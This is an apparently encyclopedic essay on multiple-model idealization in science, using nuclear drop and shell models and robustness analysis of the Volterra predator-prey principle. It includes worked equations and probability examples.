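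In the simplest version of the shell model, the levels hold 2, 6, 12, 20, 30 and 42 protons, and as many neutrons. The running totals are 2, 8, 20, 40, 70 and 112, so only the first three are magic numbers. In 1949 Maria Goeppert Mayer and, independently, Hans Jensen and his colleagues accounted for the others by assuming that a nucleon's energy depends strongly on how its spin aligns with its orbital motion. This pushes part of each higher level down into the shell below. The parts that move down hold 8, 10, 12 and 14 nucleons, and the totals become 20 + 8 = 28, 40 + 10 = 50, 70 + 12 = 82 and 112 + 14 = 126.

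The two models conflict in every sense above that concerns the models themselves. The drop model assumes strong forces that, according to the Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's *nucleus, in physics*, "considerably constrain" the nucleons' motion, while nucleons in the shell model move almost independently. Only the shell model predicts anything special at 126 neutrons. It describes separate particles in orbits, where the drop model describes a fluid. In the 1930s Niels Bohr rejected nuclear shells because he thought the forces between neighbouring nucleons were too strong for any nucleon to have an orbit of its own.

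### Why Morrison thinks perspectives do not help

A perspectivist could say that the nucleus is a drop from the perspective of classical physics and a set of shells from the perspective of quantum mechanics. Morrison replied that this does not resolve the conflict, because the perspectives contradict each other about how the nucleus is built and how its parts move, so none of them represents it in "even a quasi-realistic way". Physicists cannot drop the conflicting assumptions, because each model needs its own to make its successful predictions. They usually have no way to tell which model is more faithful. Morrison concluded that perspectivism amounts to a sophisticated form of instrumentalism, the view that models are tools for calculation and prediction and need not be true.

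Her argument is sound against someone who wants to believe both pictures, but physicists have reconciled the models more than her argument suggests. Two nucleons that collide must move into unoccupied states. In a nucleus at its lowest energy, nearly all the states within reach are full, so most collisions cannot happen. Nucleons can therefore move almost independently even though the forces between them are strong, which answers Bohr's objection.

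Physicists have also combined the models. In 1950 James Rainwater proposed keeping the shell model but letting the nucleus be non-spherical, and argued that the shell model itself explains the distortion. In the 1960s Vilen Strutinsky calculated a nucleus's energy by adding a shell correction to the energy of the drop. For lead-208, the drop formula accounts for 1,624 MeV of the binding energy, and a shell correction has to supply the other 12 MeV. Explaining fission also requires both models. The drop formula favours a split into equal halves, but uranium usually splits into unequal pieces because shells in the fragments favour some sizes over others.

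These combinations weaken Morrison's claim that the contradictory assumptions are indispensable. Physicists need a constant density and a short-range attraction to get the volume and surface terms, but they do not need nucleons that jostle like the molecules of a liquid. Her conclusion still holds for the models' pictures of the nucleus. A nucleus is not a classical fluid, and its nucleons do interact individually. The Columbia encyclopedia calls attempts to combine the best features of both models only partly successful.

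### The argument against scientific realism

Scientific realists hold that successful science is at least approximately true, because otherwise its success would be hard to explain. Several successful models that contradict one another are therefore a problem for them. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* puts it, the realist needs an explanation unless nature is contradictory too. Massimi (2018), in *Perspectival modeling*, reconstructs the argument with its hidden premises. In simplified form it runs as follows:

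1. If realism is right, successful scientific models are approximately true.
2. A model is true if it represents its target accurately, at least in part.
3. To represent a target accurately, a model must match its essential properties, those that make it the kind of thing it is, feature by feature.
4. The model's claims are true because the target really has those properties.
5. Scientists have several successful models of the same target, each of which represents it differently from the perspective of a different theory.
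6. If all these models are accurate, the target has all the essential properties that they ascribe to it.
7. Some of those properties exclude one another. A nucleus cannot be essentially a drop of fluid and essentially a set of concentric shells.
8. Realists therefore cannot accept all the successful models as approximately true.

A realist could choose one model as the accurate one, perhaps the model in which nucleons consist of quarks. But she would then have to explain why the others succeed, and why physicists who study fission or the formation of elements in stars use them instead.

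Massimi rejects the third and fourth premises. Against the fourth, she argues that no real state of affairs could make it true, from the perspective of eighteenth-century chemistry, that burning metals release a substance called phlogiston, because phlogiston does not exist. If a fictional state of affairs is enough, phlogiston theory passes the realist's test as easily as the theory of oxygen. Against the third, she points out that a picture of the Forth Bridge on a postage stamp matches the bridge feature by feature but is not a scientific model.

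The stamp shows that matching is not enough to make something a scientific model. But the third premise is about what makes a model accurate, and the picture on the stamp could be accurate without being a scientific model. Massimi's more effective point is that the premise requires models to reveal essential properties. Many realists do not claim that models do this. A realist who says only that a nucleus behaves like a drop in certain respects can also say, without contradiction, that it behaves like a set of shells in others.

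Massimi also proposes that some models serve a different purpose. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, use many models of hypothetical particles to find out which possibilities they can rule out. It isn't a problem that these models are incompatible, because nobody asserts them all. This is a good account of a search for unknown particles, but it doesn't cover the nuclear models, since physicists already know that nuclei exist and use the models to explain how nuclei behave.

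### What a realist can believe instead

Saatsi (2015), in *Models, Idealisations, and Realism*, argues that models with false assumptions can make successful predictions because those assumptions often imply a less specific true one. Suppose a model represents a system as having four parts, each linked to the other three, when the real system has six parts, each linked to three others. Suppose also that, by the laws of nature, the behaviour in question occurs in every system that has fewer than eight parts, each linked to three others. The model then predicts correctly because it is right that the system is of this kind. Its errors about the exact number of parts and which ones are linked don't affect the prediction.

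The nuclear models fit this pattern fairly well. The drop formula contains the claim that nuclear matter has a constant density and a short-range attraction, and the shell model contains the claim that nucleons fill energy levels with large gaps at certain numbers. These claims are consistent, so a realist can believe both. But Saatsi also requires the right background laws, so a classical model of a purely quantum phenomenon does not qualify, however well it predicts. His account therefore supports belief in the drop formula, which includes quantum effects, but not the belief that the nucleus is a classical fluid. He admits that radically different assumptions sometimes yield nearly the same predictions, and that a model's success may then be no reason for realism. He also deals only with prediction, not explanation.

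In his chapter in Massimi and McCoy's volume, Rice blames the problem of explaining with incompatible models on the idea that a model can explain only by accurately representing the factors that matter. He appeals instead to universality, as he does for models of optimal behaviour, and groups systems that behave alike on a large scale into a universality class. One nucleus can belong to several classes, and the drop model may share one with it and the shell model another. From each model, physicists can learn how some aspect of the nucleus would change if its size or composition were different. These facts need not conflict, even when the models' assumptions do, and the explanation consists of the facts, not the assumptions.

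The drop model is a plausible case. Water molecules and nucleons differ greatly, but both attract mainly their near neighbours, so in both cases one part of the energy grows with volume and another with surface area. But Rice only suggests that the nuclear models belong to such classes. For fluids and magnets near their critical temperatures, physicists have calculated which details stop mattering at large scales. Without a calculation of that kind, putting a model and a nucleus in the same class means little more than that they behave alike.

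Chakravartty defends realism in a related way. He rejects two separate claims that a perspectivist might make, that nobody can know facts that hold across all perspectives and that there are no such facts. He rejects both because scientists can know a thing's dispositions, which are the ways it would behave in given circumstances. For example, charged bodies exert forces on other charged bodies, which is true from every perspective even though it is only part of the truth about them. Likewise, a realist can believe that a uranium nucleus would release energy if it split and that lead-208 holds its last neutron unusually tightly.

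These replies save realism by reducing what a realist believes. She can learn a great deal from the drop and shell models about how nuclei would behave, but not what a nucleus is. Penn (2021), in *What's Really Going On*, tries to recover more by defending realism about processes and rejecting static objects altogether. A less drastic option is to use the two models for what they do well and leave the question of what a nucleus is to a more fundamental theory. A realist can accept this for nuclei because physicists know a good deal about why each model works. In a field without such knowledge, she would find it harder to say which parts of each model to believe.

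### What does not count as multiple-model idealization

Models of different things can differ in every detail without contradicting each other. An embryologist might put a model of how fruit flies form their segments, nearly all at once, beside a model of how chicks form the forerunners of their vertebrae, one pair about every 90 minutes. The philosopher Yoshinari Yoshida uses the term "juxtaposition" for displaying models of different phenomena together. Each model can be specific to its own animal, and readers learn what is general by comparing them.

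Whether two models are incompatible or merely juxtaposed depends on whether their targets are really different. The CERN Courier's *The atomic nucleus* notes that liquid-like behaviour is especially characteristic of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Physicists still apply both the drop model and the shell model to lead-208, which is heavy and has magic numbers. If they used the drop model only for heavy nuclei and the shell model only for light ones, the two would merely be juxtaposed.

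Rival hypotheses share a target, but scientists expect to choose between them. Astronomers wanted to know whether Ptolemy's or Copernicus's model of the solar system was right, rather than keep both for different aims. Veit mentions the philosopher Philip Kitcher's suggestion that a scientific community may divide its effort among competing theories to find the right one. This kind of diversity lasts only until the search ends. Two models can also stop being rivals. The liquid-drop and shell models of the nucleus were rivals when Bohr objected to shells. Physicists now use both, although they know that a nucleus is not literally a drop.

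Running one model with different settings is not multiple-model idealization either. An ecologist who tries two growth rates in the equation for exponential growth gets contradictory forecasts, but she has only one account of how the population grows and is unsure of one number in it. Weather forecasters do something similar when they run one model many times from slightly different starting conditions. When they run several models that represent the physics of clouds in conflicting ways, however, the models themselves are incompatible.

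These exclusions help answer Potochnik's complaint that the category is a dustbin. The complaint would be justified if the category included every use of several models, since that would cover nearly all of science. Excluding juxtaposed models, rivals and repeated runs leaves a specific practice, which raises the question of how scientists can rely on several models when they cannot believe all of them. Physicists still have to justify each model's idealizations separately, because the shell model's independent nucleons and the drop model's classical fluid are quite different distortions.

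Veit, by contrast, objects that the definition is too narrow, but adding compatible models would make the category broader and less informative. He defends what he calls strong model pluralism, the view that scientists need several models for almost any aspect of any phenomenon. He compares scientists to a handyman who uses several tools to repair a sink and has no reason to throw away the ones he didn't choose. But tools don't contradict each other, so the comparison leaves out the difficulty that the nuclear models raise. A scientist can believe several compatible models at once, and so needs no special justification for keeping them all.

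## How comparing models separates relevant from irrelevant features

Scientists can compare incompatible models to find out which assumptions matter to a result. If models with different false assumptions all give the same result, it doesn't depend on any assumption that only some of them make. When one model gives the result and another doesn't, some difference between the two is responsible. Philosophers call this kind of comparison robustness analysis. Levins, who summed up the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", would not rely on a result until several of his models had yielded it.

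### The procedure

In 2006 Weisberg described robustness analysis as four steps, which scientists need not take in strict order:

1. Examine a group of models of the same phenomenon and find a result that they share.
2. Find the common core, the assumptions shared by all the models that yield the result, and show that it produces the result.
3. Interpret the core as a description of causes in the world.
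4. Change the models further to find out where the link between the core and the result breaks.

Levins called the outcome a robust theorem. Weisberg states it as a conditional: other things being equal, if a system has these causes, it will have this property. The theorem leaves open whether any real system has the causes. Houkes and Vaesen, in *Robust!*, point out that the first two steps are mathematics but the third is not, since it turns a fact about equations into a claim about causes. They also note that the procedure can stop early, because models may yield the same result without sharing any structure. A scientist then learns only that several mechanisms could produce the result.

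### The Volterra principle

The proportion of predators among fish in the Adriatic rose when fishing declined during the First World War, then fell when fishing resumed. Volterra used his predator-prey equations to explain this. Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, mentions that E. Pearson disputed the fishery statistics in 1927, but the mathematical result doesn't depend on them.

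The result, now called the Volterra principle, is that killing the same proportion of predators and prey raises the average number of prey relative to predators. A poison can do this as well as a fishing net. For example, an insecticide that kills both aphids and the ladybirds that eat them should leave a larger share of aphids. Volterra's equations are

dV/dt = rV − aVP and dP/dt = abVP − mP,

where V is the number of prey, P the number of predators, r the growth rate of the prey when there are no predators, a the rate at which a predator catches prey, b the number of predators born for each prey caught, and m the predators' death rate. Unless the two populations start exactly in balance, their numbers rise and fall in the same cycle for ever.

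Dividing the second equation by P gives the predators' growth rate per head, abV − m. The number of predators returns to its starting value after a full cycle, so this rate must average zero over the cycle, and the average number of prey must be m/(ab). By the same reasoning, the average number of predators is r/a. These averages are also the equilibrium values, at which neither population would change.

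Suppose r is 1, a is 0.1, b is 0.5 and m is 0.5, with time in years and numbers per hectare. The averages are then 10 prey and 10 predators. A poison that adds 0.1 to both death rates lowers r to 0.9 and raises m to 0.6, and the averages become 12 prey and 9 predators. The number of prey rises because predators that die faster need more food to replace themselves. The number of predators falls because prey that grow more slowly can withstand fewer of them.

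This model assumes that without predators the prey would multiply without limit. An ecologist can replace that assumption by multiplying r by (1 − V/100), so that the prey population stops growing at 100 per hectare. The equilibrium is then 10 prey and 9 predators, and the poison moves it to 12 prey and 7.8 predators, so the principle still holds. The cycles, however, no longer continue forever. Small swings shrink by about 37 percent with each cycle, and the numbers settle at the equilibrium. The assumption of unlimited growth is therefore relevant to the endless cycles but not to the principle.

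Weisberg also considered predators that become full. In a simple version, each predator catches 2V/(10 + V) prey a year instead of 0.1V, so it never catches more than two. If the prey population stops growing at 25 per hectare, the poison moves the equilibrium from 10 prey and 6 predators to 15 and 3.75, so the principle still holds. If it stops at 100, the numbers cycle around the equilibrium without settling. Volterra's argument about averages then gives only the average catch, not the average number of prey, because the catch is no longer proportional to the number of prey. As Räz points out, Weisberg needed a further argument to show that the principle holds for the average numbers in such cycles.

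### The common core

Weisberg described the core shared by these models in words. The growth of the predators depends mostly on the prey, and the growth of the prey depends mostly on the predators. Räz replaced this with a theorem about one general model. Let g(V) be the growth per head of the prey without predators, and p(V) the number of prey that each predator catches in a year. Räz assumed that g never rises as the prey become more numerous, and that p always does. His proof, slightly simplified, runs as follows:

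1. At equilibrium, the growth of the prey equals the total catch, so Vg(V) = p(V)P. The ratio of predators to prey, P/V, is therefore g(V)/p(V).
2. At equilibrium, the births of predators also equal their deaths, so bp(V) = m.
3. A poison raises m, so each predator must catch more, and this requires more prey.
4. With more prey, g is no higher than before, and the poison lowers the prey's growth further. The catch p is higher.
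5. The ratio of predators to prey therefore falls.

Volterra's model and Weisberg's variants are all special cases of this general type. Räz concludes that this is why the principle holds in each of them, and that they were never independent models. He still thinks comparing them is useful because it can suggest what the general theorem might be. He advises theorists to look for such a theorem whenever models of the same mathematical form yield exactly the same result by similar derivations.

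Sometimes there may be no such theorem. Räz uses an example from the philosopher Marc Lange. The thirteenth digit of both π and e is 9, and nobody knows a common reason for this. Two models might likewise agree by coincidence. Suppose that a result survives when a scientist removes either of two idealizations separately. If no model that lacks both explains the result, she has not shown that it is independent of them, because at least one seems to be needed each time.

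### Where the principle fails

Räz looked for cases where the principle fails by relaxing his two assumptions. A small prey population may grow faster per head as it gets larger. If the growth rate per head, g, is V²/100 and each predator catches 0.1V, the equilibrium is 10 prey and 10 predators, and the poison moves it to 12 and 13.4. The share of prey falls from 50 to 47 percent, so the principle fails. However, this equilibrium is unstable. A few extra prey make the population grow faster and the numbers move away, so the equilibrium doesn't describe what an ecologist would observe. The same is true if predators catch less when prey are more numerous, for example because the prey interfere with them.

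Räz holds that his first kind of failure can also occur at a stable equilibrium, but his own condition for stability rules this out for small doses of poison. That condition requires g/p to fall as the prey increase, whereas the principle fails only if g/p rises. A clearer failure comes from letting the predators' growth depend on something other than the prey, which his general model doesn't allow.

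Suppose first that crowding adds 0.2P to the predators' death rate. The equilibrium is 50 prey and 10 predators, and the poison moves it to 48 and 9. The number of prey falls, but their share still rises slightly. Now suppose that the predators also have other food. Without the prey, a small predator population would grow at a rate of 2 per year instead of dying out, and crowding subtracts 0.25P from that rate. The poison then moves the equilibrium from 10 prey and 10 predators to 7 and 9, and the share of prey falls. The equilibria are stable in both models.

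| Model | Prey per hectare | Predators per hectare | Share of prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volterra's equations | 10 → 12 | 10 → 9 | 50% → 57% |
| Prey limited to 100 | 10 → 12 | 9 → 7.8 | 53% → 61% |
| Prey limited to 25, predators become full | 10 → 15 | 6 → 3.75 | 63% → 80% |
| Predators crowd one another | 50 → 48 | 10 → 9 | 83% → 84% |
| Predators crowd one another and have other food | 10 → 7 | 10 → 9 | 50% → 44% |

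In the last model, the poisoned prey can support only 9 predators. With one fewer predator per hectare, the loss from crowding falls by 0.25, more than the 0.1 that the poison adds, so the predators need fewer of these prey than before. The principle comes from the assumption that predators depend on the prey for their growth. Other food does not always overturn the principle. In this model, the share of prey falls only if the predators can grow faster on their other food than the prey can grow without predators.

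This failure also shows how to word the theorem. Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, required only that the two species be negatively coupled, meaning that more predators lead to fewer prey and more prey lead to more predators. They claimed that in such a system a general poison makes prey more abundant and predators less so. The predators with other food satisfy the condition, but the poison makes their prey less abundant. Räz had already criticized the condition because it leaves out how the prey grow. Weisberg's earlier wording, that the predators' growth depends mostly on the prey, excludes the counterexample, although "mostly" is vague.

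### A robust theorem and a fragile one

As an example of a robust theorem, Levins argued that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they do well in a wide range of conditions, and tend to contain several different types of individual. He derived this from three models.

The first has two environments, such as wet and dry. Each type of animal does best under one set of conditions and worse the further conditions are from it. Suppose that type A multiplies by 2 in a wet generation and by 0.5 in a dry one, that type B does the reverse, and that 60 percent of the environment is wet. The best population depends on whether the environment varies in space or in time:

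- If every animal meets both wet and dry patches during its life, growth is an ordinary average. A population of type A multiplies by 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.4 per generation. An even mixture of the two types multiplies by only 1.25, so specializing is better.
- If whole generations are wet or dry, growth is a product, because each generation multiplies what the last one left. A population of type A then multiplies by 2^0.6 × 0.5^0.4, or about 1.15 per generation, while the even mixture still multiplies by 1.25. The mixture is better.

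If the two environments are similar enough for one animal to tolerate both, a single intermediate type is best in either case.

Levins's second model has a continuous range of environments and fixes the total fitness, or capacity to survive and reproduce, that a population can spread over them. When conditions vary in time, the best population spreads its fitness in proportion to how often each environment occurs, so a more variable environment produces a broader niche. When conditions vary in space, the best population puts all its fitness into the most common environment. The third model adds one gene with two variants. In this model too, populations become varied when conditions change enough over time.

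The models' agreement is informative because the models differ. The first model represents how similar two environments are, whereas in the second, fitness in one environment contributes nothing in any other. Both ignore genetics, but the third includes it. All three assume that growth multiplies from one generation to the next when conditions vary in time, so one very bad generation can undo several good ones. This shared assumption is a good candidate for the common core.

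The theorem is less robust than these three models suggest. Suppose that A and B breed true, as asexual organisms do, and that the ratio of A to B quadruples in a wet generation and falls to a quarter of its value in a dry one. Because 60 percent of generations are wet, A eventually replaces B, although the mixture would have grown faster. For asexual organisms, the variety has to come from a type whose own offspring differ. In Levins's genetic model, animals with both variants can preserve both types if they do moderately well in every generation. Levins recognized that what evolves may not be what is best. He claimed only that populations would differ in the direction of their optimum, and said that even this was not obvious without genetics.

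His example of a fragile theorem is that species with a high rate of increase have smaller average populations. It can be derived from the logistic equation,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K,

where x is the size of the population, r its rate of increase and K the number that the environment can support. Egbert Leigh derived the same result from Volterra's equations for many species, which have no K. Two different models therefore agreed, but Levins found the reason for their agreement in a by-product of how they represent growth. A high r speeds up a population's growth when it is small, and also speeds up its decline when it is too large. If K is 1,000 and there are 1,200 animals, the population shrinks at 240 a year when r is 1 and at 120 a year when r is 0.5. Nobody intended r to measure how fast a population collapses, and whether the two rates go together depends on how the animals use their resources.

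A small change to the logistic equation reverses the result. Levins subtracted a term, px, for deaths caused by predators outside the model. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. With K at 1,000 and p at 0.2, the population settles at 600 when r is 0.5 and at 800 when r is 1. Levins concluded that biologists could not assert the theorem as a fact about animals.

### Parameters, structure and mathematical form

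Weisberg and Reisman distinguished three ways to vary a model and found that the Volterra principle holds under all three. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) describes how each works.

A result has parameter robustness when it holds for different values of the quantities in one model. Checking this for Volterra's equations requires no simulation, because the averages m/(ab) and r/a move in the right directions whatever the values of the four quantities. For Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation, researchers change the size of the board or the population and rerun the model.

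A result is structurally robust if it survives changes to the assumptions about how the system works, such as adding a limit on the number of prey. Houkes and colleagues distinguish substantial assumptions, which describe the causes at work and have some empirical support, from tractability assumptions, which make the mathematics manageable and often describe nothing real. Modellers especially want to know whether a result depends on tractability assumptions, but they cannot always find out, because a model without them may be impossible to solve.

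Representational robustness means that a result survives a change of mathematical form. Volterra's equations treat each population as a single quantity that changes smoothly. Weisberg and Reisman instead built two models that represent individual animals, with separate steps of time and space and an element of chance. The principle still held when they ran these models as simulations. Agreement between such different models is more impressive than agreement between two sets of similar equations, but its value depends on how the modeller arrived at the models. According to Houkes and colleagues, a simulation that did not show the principle was replaced by a more sophisticated one that did. Because the result helped to select the model, the model's agreement was no longer a test of the result.

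Disagreement between models can be more useful than agreement. Kevin Zollman modelled scientists who choose between two theories and share their findings, and found that communities that share less can be more likely to settle on the better theory. Models in another mathematical form gave the same result. AnneMarie Borg and colleagues then built a model in which scientists exchange arguments, and it did not reproduce the result. They traced the difference to assumptions that the earlier models lacked, which helped to specify the kinds of research to which Zollman's result applies.

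Houkes and Vaesen argue that the findings from the three kinds of variation do not combine into one robust theorem. Changing the parameters leaves the structure unchanged, so it cannot reveal a common core that the modeller didn't already know. Changing the mathematical form may leave no shared equations to serve as a core. Räz's theorem has the same limit, since it covers differential equations but not simulations of individual animals. To connect the equations to the simulations, an ecologist has to judge, without a mathematical proof, that the term aVP and a simulated wolf eating a simulated sheep represent the same cause. That judgement is reasonable here.

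### Robustness as a mark of what is real

*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt 1981) extended Levins's idea far beyond models. Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, called a thing robust if several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it agree. People believe a table is real partly because they see and feel its edges in the same place, and few illusions could deceive both senses in the same way. He suggested that seventeenth-century philosophers such as Galileo and Locke used this criterion when they placed shape and size in objects themselves, but colour and taste in the perceiver. Shape can be both seen and felt, while colour can only be seen.

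The criterion also applies to intangible things. Wimsatt cites a 1971 study in which Martha McClintock reported that the menstrual cycles of 135 women in college dormitories had synchronized into 17 groups. The women in each group also spent the most time together, so physiological and social measurements identified the same groups. Later studies have mostly failed to find such synchrony, so the example shows that agreement between two measurements is weak evidence if one of them is unreliable.

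Wimsatt used a simple calculation to show why independent derivations help. If a derivation has 20 steps and each has a 1 percent chance of containing an error, the chance that the whole derivation is free of errors is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. With a second derivation of the same length, the chance that both contain an error is only about 3 percent. This holds only if the errors are independent. Wimsatt used the term "illusory robustness" for agreement between methods that seem independent but are not. Models of one phenomenon usually share assumptions, so it is harder to judge whether their agreement is evidence of truth than to judge whether two people who check the same sum are likely to be right.

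His account also explains how disagreement can be useful. If two instruments measure the same thing and their readings differ, the difference must come from how each instrument interacts with it. By working out these interactions, a scientist learns about the instruments and can correct the measurement. Levins did much the same with the fragile theorem when he traced a surprising result to an unintended property of r.

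### Comparing models and removing assumptions

Strevens's removal test, which deletes a factor from one model and checks whether the phenomenon still follows, also separates relevant from irrelevant features. Räz's theorem is similar. Strevens weakens the exact speed of a cannonball to "fast enough to break the jar", and Räz weakens an exact equation for the growth of prey to the condition that growth per head never rises as the prey become more numerous. Everything he leaves unspecified is irrelevant to the principle, provided that the predators depend on the prey.

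Comparing a few models is weaker than leaving an assumption open, because it tests only particular alternatives to that assumption. Adding a limit of 100 prey shows that the principle holds with that limit, but not that it holds under other changes. An ecologist who tried only the model with crowded predators would have found that the share of prey still rises, and might have missed that the principle fails when the predators have other food. Levins described his method as sampling from the possible models, and a sample can leave out the models in which a result fails.

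Scientists can use comparison when removal isn't possible. Strevens starts with an accurate account of everything that influenced the event, which population biologists don't have. They also cannot delete the assumption about how prey grow, because the equations would then have no solution to examine. Comparison also avoids part of Rice's objection that a model's true and false parts cannot be separated. Each model keeps its false assumptions and the mathematics that depends on them, and the scientist compares only the results.

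In both methods, whether a feature is relevant depends on the question, as with Strevens's poisoned sultan. For example, unlimited prey growth is irrelevant to the Volterra principle but essential to the endless cycles. Structural variation finds the assumptions that make a difference to a result in the models. Houkes and colleagues describe it as a way to find difference-makers, but these assumptions correspond to difference-makers in the target only if the models describe the relevant causes correctly.

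Sometimes one model is enough to show that a factor is irrelevant. *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics* (Plutynski 2006) gives the example of Motoo Kimura's 1968 argument about neutral mutations, which neither help nor harm their carriers. In a population of N organisms with two copies of each gene, 2N copies can mutate. If each mutates at a rate u per generation, 2Nu new mutations appear per generation. Each has a 1/(2N) chance of eventually spreading to the whole population, the same as any other copy. The rate at which neutral mutations replace one another is therefore 2Nu × 1/(2N) = u, and population size cancels out. Geneticists use this rate as a baseline and take departures from it as signs of selection.

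The chance of 1/(2N) depends on the assumption that mutations are neutral, so the calculation cannot show whether that assumption is itself irrelevant. To find out, a geneticist needs a second model in which mutations are useful. If a mutation gives its carriers a small advantage s, its chance of spreading through a large population is about 2s, whatever the population's size. The rate of replacement is then about 4Nsu. With an advantage of 1 percent, the rate is 40u in a population of 1,000 and 400u in a population of 10,000, so population size is irrelevant to the rate only when mutations are neutral.

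## What agreement among false models proves

Levins's claim that truth is "the intersection of independent lies" is wrong if taken literally. Suppose one almanac gives the Earth two moons and another gives it three. Both are false, and both imply the false conclusion that the Earth has more than one moon. Any two false models share a false conclusion, because each implies that at least one of the two is true. In his 1993 reply to Orzack and Sober, Levins claimed more modestly that an inference becomes more reliable when several models lead to it. Philosophers disagree about whether this is correct and, if so, why.

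### Orzack and Sober's objection

Orzack and Sober argued that if scientists know that one of the models is true, but not which, a result shared by all of them must be true. Similarly, a doctor who is certain that a patient has one of two infections, and knows that the same antibiotic cures both, can prescribe it without another test. If scientists know that all the models are false, or don't know whether any of them is true, it is unclear why agreement should count in favour of the result. Scientists who idealize nearly always know that all their models are false.

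Models may also agree because they share a mistake, as experiments sometimes do. Early electron micrographs of bacteria showed a bag-shaped structure, which biologists named the mesosome. As Schupbach recounts in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), researchers later found that whether it appeared depended on how they prepared the samples, and concluded that the preparation had produced it. Many laboratories using the same preparation could have agreed that mesosomes exist.

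Orzack and Sober also objected to the word "independent". Levins asked for models with different simplifications but a common biological assumption, so models that follow his method are never fully independent. The simplifications aren't logically independent either. If one model assumes that animals mate at random and another that like mates with like, then if either assumption is true, the other is false. Orzack and Sober also complained, in a passage that Bycroft (2010) quotes in *Going Outside the Model*, that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition". Their most basic complaint was that scientists need only mathematics, and no observations, to establish that a result follows from several models.

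### Models and measuring instruments

The classic case for trusting agreement comes from measurement. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin argued for the existence of atoms by pointing out that thirteen different ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole, all gave about the same figure. If the figure were wrong, thirteen methods with different sources of error would have had to arrive at the same wrong number by coincidence.

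The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in 1991 that this reasoning doesn't work for models. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2024) quotes her objection that models of one phenomenon are alternatives to one another, so scientists have "at the very most one instrument which could be operating properly". Agreement among thirteen instruments is less impressive if at least twelve must be broken than if all of them might work.

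James Woodward drew a similar distinction in 2006 between measurement robustness, which is agreement among measurements, and derivational robustness, which is agreement among derivations from different assumptions. He argued that agreement among derivations does not automatically have the same value as agreement among measurements. Two measuring procedures can have unrelated sources of error, and their results depend on the thing measured, whereas two models usually share assumptions, and what follows from a false assumption doesn't depend on the target.

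Cartwright's premise is too strong if "operating properly" means being good enough for a purpose. Doboszewski and Elder describe the philosopher Corey Dethier's argument that models are tools and that scientists should judge them by whether they are adequate in a given context. Two incompatible models can both be adequate, as the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation are for a thin gas.

Agreement can also count as evidence when only one source could be right. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, imagines an investigator who knows that exactly one person in a room saw a murder. One after another, the people in the room accuse the same suspect. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten people and ten equally likely suspects, and that anyone who saw nothing names a suspect at random. The probability that the accused is guilty is 19 percent after one accusation, 28 percent after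 two and 55 percent after five. After ten it is 100 percent, because the witness must be among the accusers. This corresponds to Orzack and Sober's case in which one model is known to be true.

The calculation depends on someone in the room having seen the murder and on the others guessing independently. If nobody saw it, ten accusations are no evidence of who did it. If people repeat what they read in a newspaper, the second accusation adds much less evidence than the first. Modellers seldom know that their set contains an adequate model, and they often borrow assumptions from one another.

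### Where the common core gets its support

Weisberg replied to Orzack and Sober that agreement among models does not have to supply all the evidence. Comparing models supports only the robust theorem, the conditional that links the common core to the result. Support for the core comes from elsewhere, such as observations that the predators live on the prey in question. Scientists also have what Weisberg called low-level confirmation, evidence that a type of mathematics, such as equations for population growth, can represent this type of system.

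In 2010 Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni made a related argument about economics. Economists start with causal assumptions that they have some reason to believe, such as that buyers respond to prices, and add false ones to make the mathematics manageable. If a conclusion still follows when they replace the false assumptions, it is less likely to result from any particular one. The three saw modelling as a fallible way of inferring new causal claims from old ones, and thought that comparing models made the inference safer. They did not count agreement itself as empirical evidence.

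Deductions from well-supported premises are useful without new data, so robustness analysis can be useful even though, as critics complain, it involves no observation. But it can only rule out that a result depends on the assumptions that differ between the models. Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova object that modellers usually vary some of their idealizations and leave others in every model, so a false assumption that all the models share could still be producing the result. They conclude that robustness analysis helps scientists discover hypotheses but not justify them.

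Kuorikoski and his colleagues required that learning that a result follows from the models' shared core and one simplification should not change one's expectation that it follows from the core and another. Harris objected in 2021 that it should, because the first derivation makes it more plausible that the core, which is in both models, is responsible for the result. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts the criticism but argues that comparing models can be useful without this condition. Scientists gain some confidence whenever they show that the result doesn't need a particular false assumption, but to gain high confidence they would have to show this for every false assumption.

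### Ruling out a rival explanation

Schupbach also abandons independence and asks instead what each new agreement rules out. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. One possible explanation was that living matter had some power of movement, but Brown ruled this out by finding the same motion in powdered minerals. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion persisted. In 1905 Albert Einstein explained it by collisions with the molecules of the liquid. The experiments were informative because each eliminated an explanation that earlier ones had left open. They were not independent, since most of them shared most of their conditions, and a success with one liquid made success with another more likely.

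For models, the rival explanation of a result is usually that a simplification produced it. An illustrative example shows how much a second model can add. Suppose a scientist has derived a result from one model and thinks it equally likely that the result is due to the core or to a simplification. She builds a second model with the same core but without that simplification. If the core is responsible, the second model gives the result with probability 0.95. If the core is not responsible, the probability is 0.2, since something else in the second model might produce the result. When the second model does give the result, her confidence that the core is responsible becomes

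(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83.

If the second model keeps the simplification, it will give the result whichever explanation is right, so she learns nothing.

| What the scientist finds | Confidence that the core is responsible |
|---|---|
| One model gives the result | 0.50 |
| A second model without the simplification also gives it | 0.83 |
| A second model without the simplification does not give it | 0.06 |
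| A second model that shares the simplification also gives it | 0.50 |

Disagreement would move her further than agreement, from 0.50 to 0.06, because a core that is responsible should nearly always produce the result.

Her 0.83 is confidence about the models, not about the world. Suppose field observations make her 90 percent sure that the core is true of her system, and suppose nothing else in the system interferes. Comparing the models then raises the probability that the result is true because of the core from 0.45 to 0.74. If she were only 20 percent sure of the core, the probability would rise from 0.10 to 0.17. The comparison multiplies the probability by the same factor in both cases, but the observations determine whether the result is credible.

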